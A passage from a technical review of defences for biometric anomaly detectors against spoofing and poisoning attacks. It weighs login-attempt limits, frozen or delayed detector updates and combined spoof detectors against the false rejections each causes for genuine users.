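For π = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. Both limits assume that genuine inputs have a stable average. If genuine behaviour drifts towards the attack, the drift covers the remaining distance without any effort from the attacker.

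### What the defences cost genuine users

Limiting login attempts is the simplest defence against an attacker who learns by trial and error, since the attacking program in the EEG study needed tens of attempts to find out what worked. A limit does not stop lucky guesses, though. In one dataset from the visual task, with the threshold at the 10th percentile, an unaltered impostor recording passed 10.3% of the time and genuine users failed 23.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, a limit of three would let an impostor in 28% of the time and lock out 1.3% of genuine users. A limit of one would cut the impostor's chance to 10.3% but lock out almost a quarter of genuine users. Even a single attempt would usually get past the face system that accepted 78% of random inputs.

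If a detector updates itself, the operator can instead limit how much of the update data comes from any one source. This rejects nobody, but the detector learns more slowly from its busiest legitimate users. The limit works only if the operator can tell sources apart, because an attacker who controls many accounts or machines can spread the poisoned inputs among them.

Freezing the detector removes the risk of poisoning but also stops it from adapting. Niekurzak and colleagues' frozen speech threshold rejected 20% of genuine clips after the shift. An operator can keep a frozen copy beside the updated model and require both to accept an input. Poisoning then cannot admit anything that the frozen copy would reject, but the FRR is at least as high as the frozen copy's. A looser version lets the centre move up to a fixed distance from its original position, which also limits how much genuine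 drift the detector can follow. Kloft and Laskov's rule freezes the detector only when the FRR gets too high, but genuine drift also raises the FRR, so the rule can stop updates when genuine users need them most.

Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it, so that the FRR can be estimated reliably. The delay also gives people time to inspect the data. In their analysis, the most effective poisoned inputs lie at the edge of the acceptance region, so a reviewer could start with the highest-scoring accepted inputs, as Bashari and colleagues do with calibration data. But a poisoned input that the detector accepts may also look ordinary to a reviewer. Genuine users wait longer for the detector to adapt, and a stranger may see their recordings. An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers with junk inputs. Kloft and Laskov describe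 a related attack that causes so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off.

In *Spoofing Detectability as a Property of Biometric Characteristics*, Zoppi, Schiavone and colleagues propose running an anomaly detector for fakes alongside the identity matcher and using both results in the final decision. An attacker would then have to beat both at once. They tested detectors on eight kinds of biometric data and simulated attacks by altering feature values, so their results do not show how well the combination would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

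The gain from combining two detectors depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each has the running example's FRR of 1% and FAR of 25%, and an input must pass both. If their errors are independent, the combined FAR is 6% and the FRR is about 2%. A single detector with its threshold lowered to reach the same 2% FRR would still accept 17% of attacks. If the same fakes fool both detectors, the FAR stays at 25%, and genuine users may face extra rejections with no gain in security. Zoppi and colleagues also note that systems that collect several biometrics can be slower and harder to use.
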